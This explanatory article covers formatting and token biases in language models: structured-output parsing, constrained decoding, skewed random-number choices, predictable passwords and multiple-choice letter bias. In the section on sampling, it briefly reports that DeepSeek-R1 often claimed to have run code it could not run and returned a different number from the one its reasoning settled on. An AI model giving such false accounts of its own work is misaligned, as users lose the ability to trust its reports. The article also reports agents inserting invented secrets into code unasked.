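# Formatting and token biases in large language models and their effect on structured output

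## How a model writes structured output and how a program reads it

Formatting and token biases are systematic preferences of large language models for some ways of writing an answer over others that mean the same. A model may get a sum right when it answers in a sentence but wrong when it must put the result in a data record. Given two equally good options, it may choose the one labelled A more often. Programs increasingly read what models write, and they often fail on quirks that a human reader can usually ignore. *LatentMD* (2026), a test set of formatting errors, lists among these programs chat windows that render the text, agents that parse it to decide what to do next, and search tools that extract code from it for reuse.

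Structured output is model output that must follow a fixed form so that a program can read it. The form may be JSON, XML, a list or a single label. The program that reads it, called a parser, turns the text into data or rejects it. A parser often uses a schema, which is a written description of the fields, types and nesting that the output must have. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recount in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* that developers once had to retrain a model to produce structured output or write extra software to convert its prose. Current models can write the requested form directly.

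### Tokens and probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or symbols, often with a leading space included. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) puts the usual size at around ten thousand or more; the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 entries. At each step the model takes all the text so far, including the request, and computes a score for every entry. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Separate software, called the decoder, uses those probabilities to pick a token and appends it to the text. This repeats until the decoder picks a special end-of-output token or reaches a length limit.

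Suppose the text so far is "12 minus 5 is", and three tokens share all the probability: " 7" with 0.5, " seven" with 0.3 and " about" with 0.2. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes " 7". Sampling picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it writes " seven" in about three runs out of ten. That answer is also correct, but it is useless to a program that expects a digit. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the choice varies. The decoder divides the scores by T before turning them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, the probability of " 7" rises from 0.5 to about 0.66, and that of " about" falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. By convention, temperature 0 means greedy decoding.

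Each of those three tokens begins with a space. Many vocabularies include common words twice, once with the space that precedes a word in running text and once without it. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, a model family from Meta, "culture" is entry 70905 and " culture" is entry 7829 (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025, *Lost in Space*). Including both versions saves tokens, because a text of n words could otherwise need up to 2n − 1 tokens, with a separate one for each space. But the model learns a separate numerical representation for each entry, so the two may not behave alike.

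The same is true of numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models pick random numbers, notes that "17" and " 17" are different entries in most vocabularies and have very different probabilities. Which one is more likely depends on whether the prompt ends mid-sentence or at the start of the model's turn. A researcher who looks up only one spelling gets a plausible but wrong probability for seventeen.

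The choice of tokens used to spell an answer can even change the answer. Hamilton and Mimno asked a small Llama 3.1 model to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the words "train" and "underground" are. They allowed only bare digits in one run and only digits with a leading space in another, which look identical on a screen. The model returned a different digit in each run, although the temperature was 0 and chance played no part. The reason, as *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) explains, is that a model's probabilities depend on the exact sequence of tokens so far and not on the letters a person would see. If software steers a model into writing "racecar" as r, a, ce and car, the visible text is ordinary, but the model has to continue from an unusual token sequence, so what follows may differ.

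### One record in four notations

Take a shop that had 12 lamps and sold 5. A stock program wants a record with two fields, the item and the number left. In JSON, one of the most widely used notations for exchanging data between programs, the record looks like this:

```json
{"item": "lamp", "left": 7}
```

In XML:

```xml
<record>
  <item>lamp</item>
  <left>7</left>
</record>
```

In YAML:

```yaml
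item: lamp
left: 7
```

And in Markdown, as a list:

```markdown
- **item:** lamp
- **left:** 7
```

The notations all hold the same facts, but they leave different room for error. *RFC 8259* (Bray, 2017), the Internet standard for JSON, defines four simple types (strings, numbers, true-or-false values and an empty value called null) and two containers (objects, which hold named fields, and arrays, which hold lists). In JSON, therefore, 7 is a number and "7" is text. XML puts each value between named tags, and the 7 is text until a schema or the program treats it as a number. YAML uses line breaks and indentation instead of brackets, so a stray space can change the structure. Markdown is a notation for human readers, with marks for headings, bold type and lists. It has no data fields, so a program that needs the 7 has to know how this particular list is laid out.

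Markdown also has fenced code blocks, which cause much of the trouble in practice. A block opens with a line of three backticks, often followed by the name of a language, and closes with another line of three backticks. Chat windows display the contents in a box, but the backticks are not part of JSON syntax.

### Ways of requesting structure

The simplest way to get such a record is to ask for it in the prompt, perhaps including the schema or an example. This works with any model, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will follow the requested format.

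Providers offer stronger ways to get structured output. OpenAI's JSON mode ensures that the output is valid JSON, except in edge cases such as a reply that reaches the length limit. It does not ensure that the JSON has the right fields, so it would accept `{"answer": "seven"}` whatever fields were requested. The prompt must still mention JSON. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, a model that isn't explicitly told to produce JSON may generate an endless stream of whitespace. This is possible because JSON allows whitespace before a record begins.

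With schema-enforced output, the developer sends a schema with the request, and the provider's software blocks every token that would violate it. OpenAI introduced this in August 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that training alone brought a new version of GPT-4o to 93% on an in-house test of complicated schemas, where an older GPT-4 had scored below 40%, and that blocking invalid tokens raised the new model's score to 100%. Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a public beta for two Claude models (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*).

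In function calling, the developer describes functions that the program can run, such as one that looks up orders in a database, and gives each a schema for its inputs. The model replies with the name of a function and the inputs for it, and the program runs the function. OpenAI recommends function calling for connecting a model to tools and data, and schema-enforced replies for answers that go to the user. Both companies can enforce the schema in either case.

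The providers document exceptions to these guarantees. A model may refuse a request on safety grounds, and the refusal need not follow the schema. A length limit may cut the record short. Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, adds that the model can change the capitalization of fixed text values, returning "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema permits "Conversation topic 3", with no error message. OpenAI and Anthropic both support only part of JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, and Anthropic's version cannot enforce a minimum or maximum for a number. A model will generally supply any value the schema requires, and OpenAI cautions that it may invent one if the input has nothing to do with the schema. The company suggests telling the model in the prompt what to return in that case.

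According to Anthropic's guide, when a developer supplies a schema, Anthropic automatically adds an explanation of the expected format to the model's instructions. Supplying a schema therefore changes both the prompt and the decoder, so experimenters can't separate the two effects with a simple before-and-after comparison. The schema also constrains only the final reply, so any reasoning the model first writes in a separate "thinking" section is unconstrained.

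### Constrained decoding step by step

The technique behind schema enforcement is constrained decoding. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set it out as a short loop:

1. The software works out from the tokens so far which point in the schema the output has reached.
2. It marks every token in the vocabulary as valid or invalid at that point.
3. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
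4. The decoder sets the probability of each invalid token to zero, rescales the rest and picks one.
5. It appends the token and returns to the first step, unless it has picked the end-of-output token.

Written as a formula, in the notation of Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, with the subscripts left out:

q(v) = p(v) · 1[v valid] / Z

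Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and q(v) is the probability that the decoder uses. The term 1[v valid] equals 1 for a valid token and 0 for an invalid one. Z is the sum of p over all valid tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add to one.

Suppose the model has written `{"item": "lamp", "left":` and the schema requires a number next. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only three tokens have nonzero probability.

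| Next token | p | Valid? | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (opens a string) | 0.5 | no | 0 |
| `7` | 0.3 | yes | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |
| `8` | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |

Z is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With the mask, greedy decoding writes 7 instead of opening a string and probably writing the number as text. Masking at a single step doesn't change the relative probabilities of the valid tokens, so the odds of 7 against 8 stay at three to two. It also adds no knowledge, so if the model had given 8 more probability than 7, the record would have been valid but contained the wrong number. Over a whole output, however, masking one step at a time can shift probability between complete records.

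Z also measures how much the mask changes the model's distribution, because it is the share of probability that the model gave to valid tokens before masking. The mask changes almost nothing when Z is close to 1, but when Z is 0.01, the decoder is choosing among tokens that together had a 1% probability.

Most of the work is in finding the valid tokens, because a naive method checks the entire vocabulary at every step. Willard and Louf convert the required pattern into a finite-state machine, a set of states with permitted moves between them, and list the valid tokens for each state in advance. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five strings: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At first, only "A" is invalid. If the decoder picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain valid. Nested records need more than this, because a finite-state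 machine cannot keep track of arbitrarily many open brackets. OpenAI therefore converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves.

Tokens do not correspond one-to-one with the symbols of the notation. A brace and a brace followed by a quotation mark can be separate tokens, and either can open a JSON object. Two vocabulary entries can even have the same spelling, and the mask has to handle each of them, as *GRID* (2026), a system for writing database queries, makes explicit. Permitting the digit 7 therefore means choosing which vocabulary entries to allow. If the person who writes the grammar forgets the version with a leading space, the model can never use it.

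Constrained-decoding systems vary in how well they handle schemas. Geng and colleagues tested six of them on schemas from a collection of about ten thousand, most of them from real projects, and checked the outputs with an independent validator. The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The commercial systems supported comparatively few, but were very reliable on those they accepted.

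Besides excluding tokens, a schema supplies field names that become part of the output, and the model conditions on them when it fills in the values. Le changed a field name from "steps" to a full instruction to solve the problem step by step, keeping the structure the same. Accuracy on school mathematics rose for some models and fell for others.

### One right answer, four replies

Suppose a model works out four times, correctly, that 7 lamps are left. The stock program passes each entire reply to a strict JSON parser, then checks the result against a schema that requires text in "item" and a number in "left".

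| Reply | Does it parse? | Does it match the schema? |
|---|---|---|
| `{"item": "lamp", "left": 7}` | yes | yes |
| The same record inside a Markdown code fence | no, the parser stops at the first backtick | the check never runs |
| `Here is the record: {"item": "lamp", "left": 7}` | no, the parser stops at the H | the check never runs |
| `{"item": "lamp", "left": "7"}` | yes | no, text stands where a number belongs |

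Only the bare record works as intended. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found that some models put every JSON reply in a code fence when given a simple formatting prompt. The number in quotation marks is arguably the worst error, because a program without a schema check will accept it and go wrong later. In JavaScript, for instance, adding 1 to the text "7" gives "71".

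JSON ignores whitespace between its elements, so a parser reads "7" and " 7" after a colon as the same value, even though the two tokens may have very different probabilities. Inside quotation marks, a leading space is part of the string, so " lamp" and "lamp" are different values. If the entire output is a single label, a program that compares it with "A" will reject " A" unless it trims the space first.

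A more lenient parser would strip the backticks, skip to the first brace and convert "7" into a number. All four replies would then pass, even though the model had written the same text. The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the parser, so rates from studies that use different parsers are not directly comparable.

### Parsing, being right, and depending on the format

It is easy to confuse three questions: whether the output parses and matches the schema, whether the answer is right, and whether the answer would have been the same in another format. In the lamp example, only the first varied.

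Format compliance is the share of outputs that follow the requested format. Task accuracy is the share of answers that are right, whatever their format. Usable accuracy is the share of outputs that are both right and readable by the parser. Galeone and colleagues call this "output accuracy". They gave four models school arithmetic problems without formatting instructions and scored the replies against a JSON requirement. Between 77% and 85% of the answers were right, and none was usable. This is unsurprising because the prompts didn't ask for JSON, but measuring only task accuracy would have missed the problem.

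Usable accuracy cannot be calculated from task accuracy and format compliance alone. If 80 of 100 answers are right and 70 outputs comply with the format, the number that do both could be anywhere from 50 to 70. In *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) estimate task accuracy by dividing usable accuracy by format compliance. With 56 usable answers among 70 compliant outputs, the estimate is 80%. This avoids extracting answers from malformed text, but it assumes that malformed replies are right as often as the others. If a model loses the format mainly on hard questions, the estimate is too high. Do and colleagues treat it as reliable only where compliance is high enough, which was the case for 78.3% of their results.

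A program can fail to extract a correct answer from a model's output. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) first tried to parse each output and searched for answer patterns when parsing failed. On competition mathematics, the search repeatedly missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, which made the formats look more harmful than they were, so they switched to a second language model as judge.

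Output format bias is a systematic difference in a model's performance between formats that carry the same answer. Detecting it requires an experiment, because a single output cannot show what the model would have written in response to a different request. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a task of joining the last letters of several words, where the model gets the same item right in some formats and wrong in others. One such item is weak evidence of a systematic difference, so establishing the bias takes many questions. Do and colleagues measure it as the variance of estimated accuracy across formats. If accuracy is 80% in one format and 70% in another, each lies 5 percentage points from the mean, and the variance is 25 squared percentage points.

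Token bias is a model's tendency to give some tokens more probability than their meaning in the task warrants. The clearest example is a request for a random number from 1 to 30. Each integer should get a probability of one thirtieth, so Ansari can measure any excess exactly. In most tasks the warranted probability is much harder to determine, because some tokens should be favoured, as 7 should be after "12 minus 5 is". Token bias can produce output format bias, for example when a notation requires labels that the model rarely writes. But a format can also make answers worse for unrelated reasons, such as leaving the model no room to work out the answer before stating it.

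Format cost is accuracy with free-form answers minus accuracy when a format is required. A model that gets 80% right in free prose and 74% in JSON has a format cost of six percentage points. A negative cost means the format helped. Lee and colleagues, who call it the "format tax", run the same prompt with and without masking to separate the effect of masking from the effect of asking for a format. The comparison with free prose is harder to control because the two prompts necessarily differ. If one prompt invites more reasoning than the other, the measured format cost includes the effect of that difference.

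## Token preferences read from the model's own probabilities

Asking a model for a random number is a clean test of token bias, because every answer should be equally likely. In a multiple-choice test, a model may favour the letter A partly because A is correct.

Ansari asked 18 lines of open-weight models for a random number in five ranges, which started at 1 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the models and read all their probabilities. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Fifteen of the lines had two usable versions of the same model: a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, which is the base model trained further to follow requests.

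### Adding up the spellings of a number

Earlier researchers had asked a model for a number many times and counted the answers. Ansari instead calculated the probability of each integer n:

P(n) = Σ [P(v₁) · P(v₂ | v₁) · …] · P(stop | v)

Here v is a sequence of tokens that spells n, and the bracketed term is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum covers two spellings, with and without a leading space. The last factor is the probability that the reply stops right after the number, with an end-of-output token or a line break.

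Without the stop factor, the probability of 1 would include the probability of 17. Suppose a model writes 17 as two tokens, "1" and then "7", and begins 30% of its replies with "1". After "1", it stops with probability 0.1 and writes "7" with probability 0.6. After "17", it always stops. The probability of the answer 1 is then 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and that of 17 is 0.3 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.18. Leaving out the stop factor would give 1 a probability of 0.30.

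The P(n) usually add up to less than one, because a model may open with "Sure" or write a sentence. Their sum is the share of replies that consist of a bare integer in the range. Ansari divides each P(n) by this valid share and then measures how far the result is from an even spread, using the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |P(n) / valid share − 1/N|

This is the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. Suppose a model must choose from 1 to 4, and 80% of its replies are valid:

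| Integer | P(n) | Divided by 0.80 | Difference from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.600 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.175 | 0.075 |

The differences add up to 0.70, so the distance is 0.35. It would be 0 for an even spread and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 if one integer had all the probability.

The valid share can change the ranking of models. The base version of Mistral-7B had a distance of 0.061 for integers up to 30, which would make it the most even model in the study, but only 2.7% of its probability was on valid replies. Ansari therefore excluded models with a valid share below 10%. That left the base version of OLMo-2-7B as the most even, with a distance of 0.063 and a valid share of 99.5%.

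As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 replies from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The calculated probability of its most probable integer, 15, was 0.579, and the observed frequency was 0.587. The close match supports the method, but the check covered only one model under one setting. The calculation skips unusual tokenizations, such as "1" followed by "7" in a vocabulary that has "17" as a single token, so each P(n) is strictly a lower bound.

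### The effect of instruction tuning

A base model may not respond to a chat request, so Ansari gave the base models two example questions with answers, then a third question ending in "A:". For the tuned models, the software began the reply with "Answer: ". Both kinds of model therefore had to write the number next, although their prompts differed.

In all 15 pairs, the tuned model was further from an even spread than its base model at N = 30. Fifteen coin tosses would all land the same way about once in 16,000 tries, but models from the same company share data and methods, so the pairs are not independent in the way that tosses are. The size of the change varied a great deal:

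| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned gemma-3-4b, a Google model, gave 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places. This puts its distance from a uniform distribution at about 0.967, the largest possible for 30 integers.

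Tuning did not give the models a common favourite number. The probability of 17 rose with tuning in ten pairs of base and tuned models and fell in five. In Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 0.178, more than five times an even share, to 0.0004. The favourite varied less between models over short ranges. Across the 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt that Ansari tested, the most common favourite from 1 to 10 was 7, in 28 combinations, and the most common from 1 to 100 was 42, in 13.

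The tuned models were more alike in the numbers they rarely returned. Base models returned the endpoints, 1 and N, only 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the average integer between them. For tuned models, the typical figure was 0.001 or less. Base models returned multiples of 10 about as often as a uniform choice would, but tuned models returned them at only 6% of that uniform rate for N = 30 and almost never for N = 100. The N = 100 result is better evidence because the N = 30 result rests on just two integers, 10 and 20.

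Tuned models also leaned towards odd numbers, though a large majority did so only at N = 100. Ansari removed the favourite, the endpoints and the multiples of 5 before comparing the remaining odd and even numbers. At N = 100, the typical tuned model still gave the odd numbers about twice the probability of the even ones. Without these exclusions, models choosing from 1 to 5 appeared to prefer odd numbers by more than seven to one, because the usual favourite, 3, is odd.

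People have similar habits. Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka (1976) asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. When their data are pooled with three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous, which rules out the endpoints, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3. Ansari observes that this explanation only partly fits the tuned models. The models leave out the endpoints but generally not the midpoint, and the explanation does not cover round numbers. Tuning data written or rated by people might have passed on some of these habits, but Ansari did not test this.

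The decoder contributes little to the bias. Many systems use nucleus truncation, or top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 1, truncation added a median of 0.035 to the distance from an even spread, and never more than 0.082. The preference is therefore in the model's own probabilities, so changing the truncation rule would not remove it.

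Hardware can change individual answers. Ansari ran many of the models on two machines that round numbers differently. Under greedy decoding, both machines produced the same integer in 117 of 125 comparisons. In the other eight, the top two candidates were nearly tied, and a rounding difference was enough to change the answer.

### What sampling adds and what it hides

Ansari's method requires the model's full probabilities, which companies with closed models do not provide. The researcher must also know where in the reply the number will appear. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first. The Qwen3 models begin with a marker that opens the reasoning, and in one of them that marker had a probability of 0.99965. Ansari switched off the reasoning, which is on by default. Researchers still have to collect samples from large, closed or reasoning models. Ansari's main results also rest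 on one request, in English.

Hopkins, Renda and Carbin (2023) used samples to show that models asked for random numbers do not produce an even spread. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, made 75,600 calls to six models, 100 for each combination of model, language, range and temperature. One model, DeepSeek-R1, reasoned before answering, sometimes for minutes. In more than 60% of the replies examined, it proposed a Python function for random numbers, and it often claimed to have run the function, although it could not run code. It also considered coin flips, dates and the letters of random words, but mostly arrived at numbers similar to the other models'. The number it settled on in its reasoning often differed from the one it returned.

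Sampled answers depend on the decoder as well as the model's probabilities, and small samples are noisy. If a perfectly uniform generator draws 100 numbers from 1 to 100, about 37 of the 100 possible values will never appear, and the measured distance from an even spread will be about 0.37. A researcher with 100 answers can therefore tell that a model nearly always returns 42, but not whether it gives 38 half the probability of 39. Researchers also tend to discard replies they cannot parse, so their results don't show what share of replies was valid.

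Sampling has confirmed the effect of tuning in larger models. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) collected 1,500 valid integers from 0 to 10 from each of several Llama 3.1 models, comparing the base model with four versions tuned in different ways, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. All four tuned versions returned 7 far too often, and a statistical measure of unevenness was at least roughly ten times higher for them than for the base model. The 70-billion-parameter models were less even than the 8-billion-parameter ones. Since 7 was also the base model's most frequent answer, tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

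West and Potts then asked for ten numbers in one reply. The totals for each integer became much more even, but the sequences were still not random. Tuned models most often gave ten different integers, which would happen in only about one in 650 sequences of fair, independent draws from 11 integers.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) extended the comparison to 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 15 target distributions, from a weighted coin to heavy-tailed curves. For each target, the researchers collected 1,000 values in a single reply and another 1,000 in separate calls, then applied a standard statistical test. In single replies, the median model passed for one of the 15 targets and the best model passed for six. In separate calls, ten models passed for none, and the eleventh passed only for the weighted coin. The errors were often large,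 although a test on 1,000 values can fail a model for a fairly small one. For an even spread between 0 and 1, the values from separate calls would have had to move by about 0.15 on average to match the target, compared with about 0.01 for the better single replies.

The bias is worse when a model generates each number in a separate call than when it writes the numbers as a list. Zhao and colleagues favour the explanation that a model writing a list can correct for the earlier numbers in its context, which separate calls lack. Programs that fill in records usually make separate calls.

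### Coin flips and passwords

The same pattern appears in symbols other than integers. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked several models to flip a coin. Llama 3 returned heads in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. When the models wrote sequences of 20 flips, more than 94% of the sequences began with heads, compared with a little over 80% of sequences invented by people. The models also switched between heads and tails too often. In a clinical version of the experiment, Llama 3.1 was asked to assign 20 patients at random to treatment or control, and it switched between the two 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair process.

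Llama 3's switching rate also depended on how the flips were written. It switched between heads and tails too often (64.9% of the time) with spaces between the letters and too rarely (38.2%) without separators, although a parser could read the same data from either notation. Van Koevering and Kleinberg suspected that the cause was tokens containing several flips, such as "HT", which Llama 3.1 used in about a quarter of its steps. But blocking those tokens barely changed Llama 3.1's switching rate, so the cause remains unclear.

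Predictability is directly harmful in passwords. For its report *Vibe Password Generation*, the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. It got only 30 different passwords, one of which appeared 18 times. No password repeated a character, and none contained an asterisk. The report suggests that the model may avoid asterisks because they have a special meaning in Markdown. Gemini 3 Flash used them freely, so not all models avoid them.

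Security engineers measure password strength in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A random 16-character password drawn from the 70 characters that Irregular counted would have about 98 bits. The firm estimated 27 bits for Claude's passwords by calculating the entropy at each position and adding the results. This estimate is too high because it treats the characters as independent. Twenty-seven bits corresponds to about 134 million guesses, but an attacker who tried only the most common password would have been right 36% of the time.

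For GPT-5.2, Irregular could read some of the probabilities directly, because OpenAI's interface returned the five most probable tokens at each step. One 20-character password had an estimated 20 bits of entropy, whereas a random one would have more than 120. At one position, the model gave the digit 2 a probability of 99.7%. The entropy estimate comes from a single reply, but the 50 passwords the firm collected from the model also followed a narrow pattern, and nearly all began with "v".

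Even at temperature 1.0, the highest setting available for Claude, the most common password still came up twice in ten attempts. Coding agents can run a random generator, and the newest ones that Irregular tested usually did so when asked to "generate" a password, but they often made one up when asked to "suggest" one. Agents also wrote invented secrets into configuration files and code without the developer asking for them. One invented access key alternated between digits and letters for 24 characters, a pattern that random hexadecimal characters would produce about once in 36 million keys.

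### Arbitrary values in a schema

Many schemas have fields for which any value of the right type will do, such as a sample name, a test identifier or an assignment to one of two groups. Evstafev (2025), in *The Paradox of Stochasticity*, had three small models write JSON records of fictional people, each with a first name, last name and date of birth. Of 889 records that matched the schema, 68.4% had the first name John or Jane, and 70.4% had the last name Doe or Smith. These names dominated at every temperature from 0 to 1.

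In trials by Zhao and colleagues, models remained biased even when given explicit proportions to follow. The researchers asked six models to write medical multiple-choice questions and to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put 46.8% of them at B and 5.5% at D. In another test, the models described people in coats of seven colours, which should have been equally common. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

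Validation cannot catch this kind of error. "John" is a valid first name, 17 is a valid integer and "B" is a valid answer key, so every record passes. The error shows up only when someone counts values across many records, or when two records get the same supposedly unique identifier. Constrained decoding doesn't help either, because masking doesn't change the relative odds of the valid tokens. The tuned gemma-3-4b would still write 17 under a mask that allowed only the integers from 1 to 30.

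For the same reason, one of the two remedies in Ansari's study would not work. It rescales the model's probabilities over the valid answers and samples from the result, but those rescaled probabilities are the ones that had a distance of 0.966. The other remedy, drawing the value from an ordinary random number generator, removes the bias. The simplest way to do this is to leave the field out of the model's schema and let the program fill it in. If the model needs the value for the rest of its answer, the program can put it in the prompt. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found that recent closed models, with reasoning switched on, based their yes-or-no choices in JSON on an irrelevant identifier but followed a supplied random number almost every time.

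## Experiments that change the tokens and keep the meaning

Random-number requests reveal token bias directly, but most tasks do not. If a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, researchers cannot tell from its probabilities how much of the preference comes from the letter and how much from the text beside it. They can test whether the tokens matter by changing them while keeping the task the same. For example, they relabel the options, reverse a rating scale or rename a JSON field, then check whether the answers change.

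### Option letters and option positions

Much of this work uses MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the right answer to the same position in every question. The 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's original Llama got 68.2% right when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Scores for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, ranged from 60.9% when the answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C.

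The researchers considered two possible causes, token bias and position bias. Token bias means the model gives extra probability to a letter such as A, whatever text is beside it. Position bias means the model gives extra probability to the option in a particular place, such as the top of the list, whatever its label. In an ordinary list A is always at the top, so both biases produce the same results.

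Zheng and colleagues measured the imbalance as the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the model's recall for each letter. The recall of A is the share of questions with A as the right answer that the model gets right. The standard deviation is 0 for a model that does equally well on every letter. A model that always answers A has recalls of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, so its standard deviation is 43. Counting how often the model picks each letter would be less reliable, because a good model should pick C more often if C is right more often.

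They then tried to separate the causes. In one test they put the letters beside the options in random order, so that B could stand at any position. In another they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option. GPT-3.5 gave these results on MMLU:

| Labels | Spread of recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 67.0% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% |
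| A to D in random order | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7% |

Randomising the letters barely changed the spread for GPT-3.5, whereas removing them almost eliminated it. If the model had mainly favoured a position, randomising the letters would have distributed that preference over all four and reduced the spread. Zheng and colleagues concluded that token bias was a primary cause.

Removing the letters also changes how the model answers. GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option. For the open models, the researchers calculated the probability of each option's text, adjusted it for length and chose the option with the highest result. The drop in bias could come from the new procedure as well as from the missing letters. Several of the 20 models remained clearly biased without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

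Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran a similar shuffling test on 11 open models. They moved each letter together with its text, while Zheng and colleagues had moved the letters and left the texts in place. In both tests, the letter no longer indicates the position. The 2024 results were inconclusive because the change in bias varied too much from model to model to rule out position bias.

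Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the letters with rare characters that have no natural order, including a section sign and a Cyrillic letter. Accuracy fell in every model, and most models became more biased. Shuffling either the symbols or the texts beside them changed the bias unpredictably. They ran these shuffles on only three MMLU subjects, which they had edited by hand because an option such as "both A and B" stops making sense when the others move. The results with rare symbols show that the bias does not depend on the letters A to D. But the symbols also make the question look odd, and a model that is less sure of the answer may be more susceptible to any bias. They could not determine how much each cause contributes.

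A cleaner comparison changes one factor at a time. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, asked every question twice, with one of three changes. Applied to a question about the capital of Ecuador, the changes look like this:

| Version | Top line | Next line | Next line | Bottom line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Lima | B. Quito | C. La Paz | D. Bogotá |
| New letters, same order | D. Lima | C. Quito | B. La Paz | A. Bogotá |
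| Same letters, new order | D. Bogotá | C. La Paz | B. Quito | A. Lima |
| Both new | A. Bogotá | B. La Paz | C. Quito | D. Lima |

The two versions that change a single factor have the same backward labels, so they look equally odd. The researchers counted the questions on which the model chose a different answer text after the change. On MMLU, Google's PaLM 2 changed 15.9% of its answers when the letters changed and 25.6% when the order changed. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 24.2% and 31.0%. Across three commercial models and six benchmarks, changing the order altered more answers than changing the letters in 17 of 18 cases. Three Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

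This may not contradict the earlier result for GPT-3.5, because the studies used different versions of the model and measured different things. A model can change many answers and still have balanced recalls if it switches from A to D as often as from D to A. GPT-3.5 could therefore have been sensitive to order without favouring any one position. Most of the models that Wei and colleagues tested were also more sensitive on harder questions, so the size of the effect depends on the benchmark.

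### Correcting for the model's prior

A developer can correct the bias without knowing its cause. Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a letter is the product of two parts, rescaled to sum to one:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option text)

The prior is the model's tendency to choose a letter regardless of the text beside it, and the belief is its tendency to choose that text. If each text appears once beside each letter, the beliefs affect all the letters equally, so any remaining difference between letters must come from the prior.

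Suppose a question has two options, Lima and Quito. With Lima at A, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. With Quito at A, it gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. It picks A both times, so its answer depends entirely on the arrangement. The correction works as follows:

1. Take the geometric mean for each letter. For A it is √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.849, and for B it is √(0.2 × 0.1) = 0.141.
2. Rescale these to sum to one. The prior is 0.857 for A and 0.143 for B.
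3. Divide the original probabilities by the prior. With Lima at A, this gives 0.8 / 0.857 = 0.93 for Lima and 0.2 / 0.143 = 1.40 for Quito.
4. Rescale again. Lima gets 0.4 and Quito 0.6, so the corrected answer is Quito.

With four options, the method uses four arrangements instead of all 24. Running every question four times would still take a lot of computation, so the researchers estimate an average prior from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and apply it to the rest. The correction mostly changed low-confidence answers, and it turned more wrong answers into right ones than the reverse. A prior estimated on one subject area also reduced the bias in others, although accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the areas were very different.

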